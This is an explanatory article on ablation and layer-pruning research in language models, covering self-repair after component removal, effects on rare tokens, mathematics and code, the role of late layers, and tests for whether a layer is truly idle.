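*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Removing a component can have a small total effect for two reasons. Suppose the component adds 3 to a score. In one model, a later component always cancels whatever the first one added. In another, a later component is a backup that adds 3 only when the first one is missing.

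| | First component | Later component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, first component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, first component removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The total effect is zero in both models. With complete erasure, the first component makes no difference to the score unless some layer uses its contribution before it is erased. With a backup, the first component provides the entire contribution while the model is intact.

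### Self-repair in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention or MLP with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of all later parts changed.

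In "The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations", disabling the attention part of layer 18 on one prompt made the attention part of layer 20 raise the right answer's score more than before. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. It also found partial erasure, in which some late MLPs normally lower the score of the model's preferred token. These MLPs lowered it less once the attention output that promoted the token was removed.

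In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing an attention part that directly adds 2 to a score would therefore lower the score by only about 0.6. Compensation followed direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a straight-line fit explained 92% of the variation. So ranking parts by the damage from removing them can badly underrate the ones that contribute most.

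Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several model families, using up to a million tokens of general text. They also found self-repair, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, later parts of the model might restore almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another.

Part of the repair comes from normalization alone. Removing a head often shortens the final stream, so normalization divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution counts for more. If r and r′ are the divisors before and after the removal, and s is the token's original score, then

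change in score = (r/r′ − 1) s − (r/r′) × direct effect

With a score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in length hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. In one head of Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero shortened the stream on every token they examined, while substituting an output from other text shortened it on 91%. Skipping a layer also sets an output to zero, so it may be especially prone to this kind of repair.

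But when normalization makes up for a drop in the right token's score, it may not make up for the drop in that token's probability. If a rival token has a score of 14, the same 2% rescaling raises it to 14.28 while raising the right token from 15 to 15.3. The right token gains 0.3, but its lead grows by only 0.02.

Both studies removed parts of layers. The evidence for whole layers comes from Patrawala and colleagues, who subtracted one layer's entire contribution from the next layer's input. The next layer's output normally pointed partly against that contribution, but after the subtraction it pointed partly in the same direction, most strongly in early layers. This suggests that the next layer can supply some of what a skipped layer would have added. The measure covers only direction, so it does not show how much the next layer supplies. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that the altered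 input is unlike anything in normal use.

It is unclear why models repair themselves. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the reason. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that many components each move the current guess closer to the answer. If an early component fails to do a task, signs that the task is unfinished remain in the stream, and a later component responds to them. As evidence, they describe heads that copy a name from earlier in the text and later "backup" heads that normally do not. The backup heads began copying names too when they received the stream that the first heads usually read. But induction heads seem to have no such backup, so a model may repair only some functions.

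### Rare tokens and exact answers

A layer can also be essential for a few tokens yet barely affect the average loss. Rushing and Nanda found that attention heads tend to have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they examined the top 2% of tokens for each head. If skipping a layer raised the loss by 1 nat on one token in 40 and changed nothing else, perplexity would rise by only 2.5%.

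When Garcia removed layer 17 from Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by the same amount, but performance fell far more on LAMBADA than on the other benchmarks. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained as Garcia removed more layers, choosing them by swap distance and testing 500 questions per benchmark.

| Layers removed | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | WinoGrande | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
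| 1 | 95.7% | 96.0% | 100.3% | 74.9% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 92.5% | 94.6% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 95.5% | 68.3% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 61.0% |

The first removal alone caused nearly two-thirds of the LAMBADA loss from removing five layers. Judged by WinoGrande alone, layer 17 would look idle.

The contrast between LAMBADA and the other benchmarks more likely comes from the competition the right answer faces than from guessing. On HellaSwag the right answer has to beat three alternatives, and on LAMBADA it has to beat the whole vocabulary. If the right word has a score of 10, the best other word 9.5 and the best wrong option on a multiple-choice test 6, lowering the right word's score by 1 makes the LAMBADA answer wrong but leaves the multiple-choice answer unchanged. Guessing explains little of the contrast, because the shortened model keeps about 94% of its HellaSwag accuracy above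 the 25% expected by chance.

*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) examines why shortened models fail and identifies a clear transition in how they reach a decision. However, it focuses on multiple-choice questions, which can limit what it shows about these failures.

### Mathematics and code after a removal

The most dramatic reported loss is in *Llama SLayer 8B*, where accuracy on GSM8K and HumanEval fell to zero. The paper mentions this only in passing and doesn't say which layers the researchers deleted or how many. Llama 2 7B, one of the paper's two models, solves few of these problems even when intact, so it had little accuracy to lose.

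Shrestha and colleagues provide better evidence by removing single layers from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Removing some layers, including some early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, had almost no effect on scores on GSM8K or a stricter version of HumanEval. Removing others caused sharp drops, and the depths of those layers differed between models. Losing a layer therefore does not always reduce a model's score to zero.

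Something similar happens after heavier pruning. In their recovery experiments, Shrestha and colleagues typically removed a quarter of the layers, then trained all the remaining weights on the full model's answers to GSM8K's training questions. The table gives accuracy on the test questions.

| Model | Full model | After pruning | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
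| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

The models still fell far short even though they were trained on the same kind of questions as those on the test. With more general training data, the pruned Llama recovered about 91% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks where it had to write an answer.

Shrestha and colleagues say that earlier work, including *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), largely blamed such failures on models getting stuck in repetitive text. Their own results show that repetition does not fully explain the failures. Near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama, the text was still largely fluent, but specific skills failed. For instance, removing layer 23 of Qwen caused a jump in unmatched parentheses in its code.

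Without layer 24, Mistral kept generating rambling text after giving a valid answer, so the layer evidently helps the model stop. Its benchmark scores did not drop, because the scoring ignored everything after the answer.

Even a large amount of retraining has not always restored these skills. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed, retrained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After Shrestha and colleagues tuned it further, it still did badly on one-token arithmetic and solved only 23.9% of GSM8K problems. Its developers reported better results after additional training on mathematics and code, so the loss may not be permanent.

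### Independent but important late layers

Late layers are the usual suspects for idleness. Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B in turn, using ten GSM8K problems, and measured the consequences for later layers and for the output separately. For each later layer l, they computed

‖f_l − f̄_l‖ / ‖f_l‖

where f_l is the layer's contribution in the intact model and f̄_l its contribution after the skip. A value of 0 means that the later layer did exactly what it would have done anyway. They took the largest value over all tokens and problems, reasoning that a model might need some late layers only rarely. For the output, they measured the distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities, again taking the maximum.

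Skipping a layer in the second half of the model hardly changed the later layers' contributions, but it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. Another version of the test skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the computation or predictions at those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

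Taking the maximum makes the small effect on later layers more convincing, because even the most affected token changed little. But it weakens the comparison of predictions, because a layer that matters greatly for one token scores as high as one that matters greatly for all of them. The result shows that every late layer does something, since each substantially affects at least one prediction, but it does not show that late layers are as important as early ones on average.

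Csordás and colleagues describe these late layers as independent but important. Suppose the right token has a score of 3 and 1,000 other tokens have scores of 0. Two late layers each add 3 to the right token's score without using each other's output. With both layers, the right token gets 89% of the probability. Skipping the first doesn't change what the second adds, but the probability falls to 29%. Such layers can also run in parallel or swap places without loss, so a model working well after its layers are reordered is not evidence that those layers do nothing either.

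The two measurements together separate several cases that a single benchmark score would mix up.

| Change in later layers | Change in the current prediction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Later layers build on this layer |
| Small | Large | The layer works independently |
| Large | Small | Later layers compensate |
| Small | Small | The layer may be idle on this input, or redundant |

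Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the stream after each layer. From about the middle of the model onward, the resulting predictions moved steadily closer to the final ones. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and produces little that later tokens use.

### The case that depth is underused

Layers that refine a prediction still do something, but this may be a poor use of half of a model's layers. Stacking layers should let a model build complex results out of simpler ones. If late layers only make small, independent adjustments, a shallower or differently designed model might do as well.

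Csordás and colleagues found several signs of this. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' contributions drop sharply near the middle, relative to the stream's length. Some decline would occur in any model of this design. If every layer added a perpendicular vector of length 1, the stream's length would grow as the square root of the number of layers, so layer 10's vector would be about 33% as long as the stream and layer 80's only 11%. Training could offset this by enlarging the weights of late layers, but most training recipes penalize large weights. This smooth decline doesn't explain the sharp drop, which the model seems to have learned.

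They then tested whether harder problems use more layers. For each problem, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens:

depth score = Σ l e_l / Σ e_l

The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps needed to answer a factual question. There were only 20 examples at each level, and the score leaves out work that affects only the current token. A model that writes out its reasoning can also handle a harder problem by using more tokens instead of more layers. Even so, the score should have risen somewhat if the model built up intermediate results from layer to layer.

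They also fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model may spread similar computations over more layers. They tested only this pair of models.

This pattern has exceptions. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem to work independently and the model combines their results from about layer 40 onward, so the late layers depend heavily on earlier ones. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The transformer design therefore allows this use of depth, but ordinary language training may not encourage it.

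Protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, give broadly similar results. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of skip test to 26 models from seven families. Many of these models predict hidden amino acids from the context on both sides, so there are no "future" tokens. For these models, the test skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at other, hidden positions.

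In most model families, skipping a late layer changed the later computation only slightly, and the contrast with earlier layers usually grew with model size. In the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM2, a widely used family, a large share of the layers in the second half had only this slight effect. In ESM3, which also takes in protein structure and function, the layers with the weakest effects were mainly the earliest ones.

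These tests measure only what a layer does for other positions, so they can't show the distinction the Llama experiment revealed between an idle layer and a late one that improves the prediction at its own position. Siji and colleagues also converted the stream after each ESM2 layer into a prediction. Agreement with the model's final top choice rose most in the last layers of the larger versions, so those layers were still changing which amino acid ranked first. This suggests that late layers do more than adjust confidence.

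Csordás and colleagues compared 132 language models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper models scored higher, even after controlling for width. The evidence supports the claim that many late layers contribute less than they could, but not the stronger claim that they contribute nothing.

### Tests for an idle layer

A claim that a layer is idle should rule out each of the other explanations for a small drop in score.

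| Other explanation | Test | Expected result for an idle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Another layer does the same job | Remove the layer together with each of several others | Never more damage than removing the other layer alone |
| Later layers compensate | Measure its direct effect in the intact model, and how later layers change without it | Both close to zero |
| Normalization hides the loss | Repeat the test with the final divisor held fixed | Still no loss |
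| The layer matters only for rare tokens | Report the worst-affected tokens as well as the average | No group of tokens with a clear loss |
| The benchmark is too easy to pass | Test exact words, arithmetic, code and long answers | No loss on any of them |
| The effect appears later in the text | Skip the layer on early tokens and measure later ones | No change |

Someone who only wants a smaller model doesn't need to know whether a removed layer was idle, redundant or replaced by a backup, as long as the shortened model does well enough on the tasks it will face. The distinction matters for claims about how the intact model works and for predicting the effect of removing another layer.

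Layer 17 of Qwen3-8B fails the test on exact words. The few layers in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments whose removal barely affected mathematics or code are better candidates for doing nothing. They have passed a harder test than most, but other layers could still be compensating when one of them is removed. Removing them in pairs would be a simple way to check.
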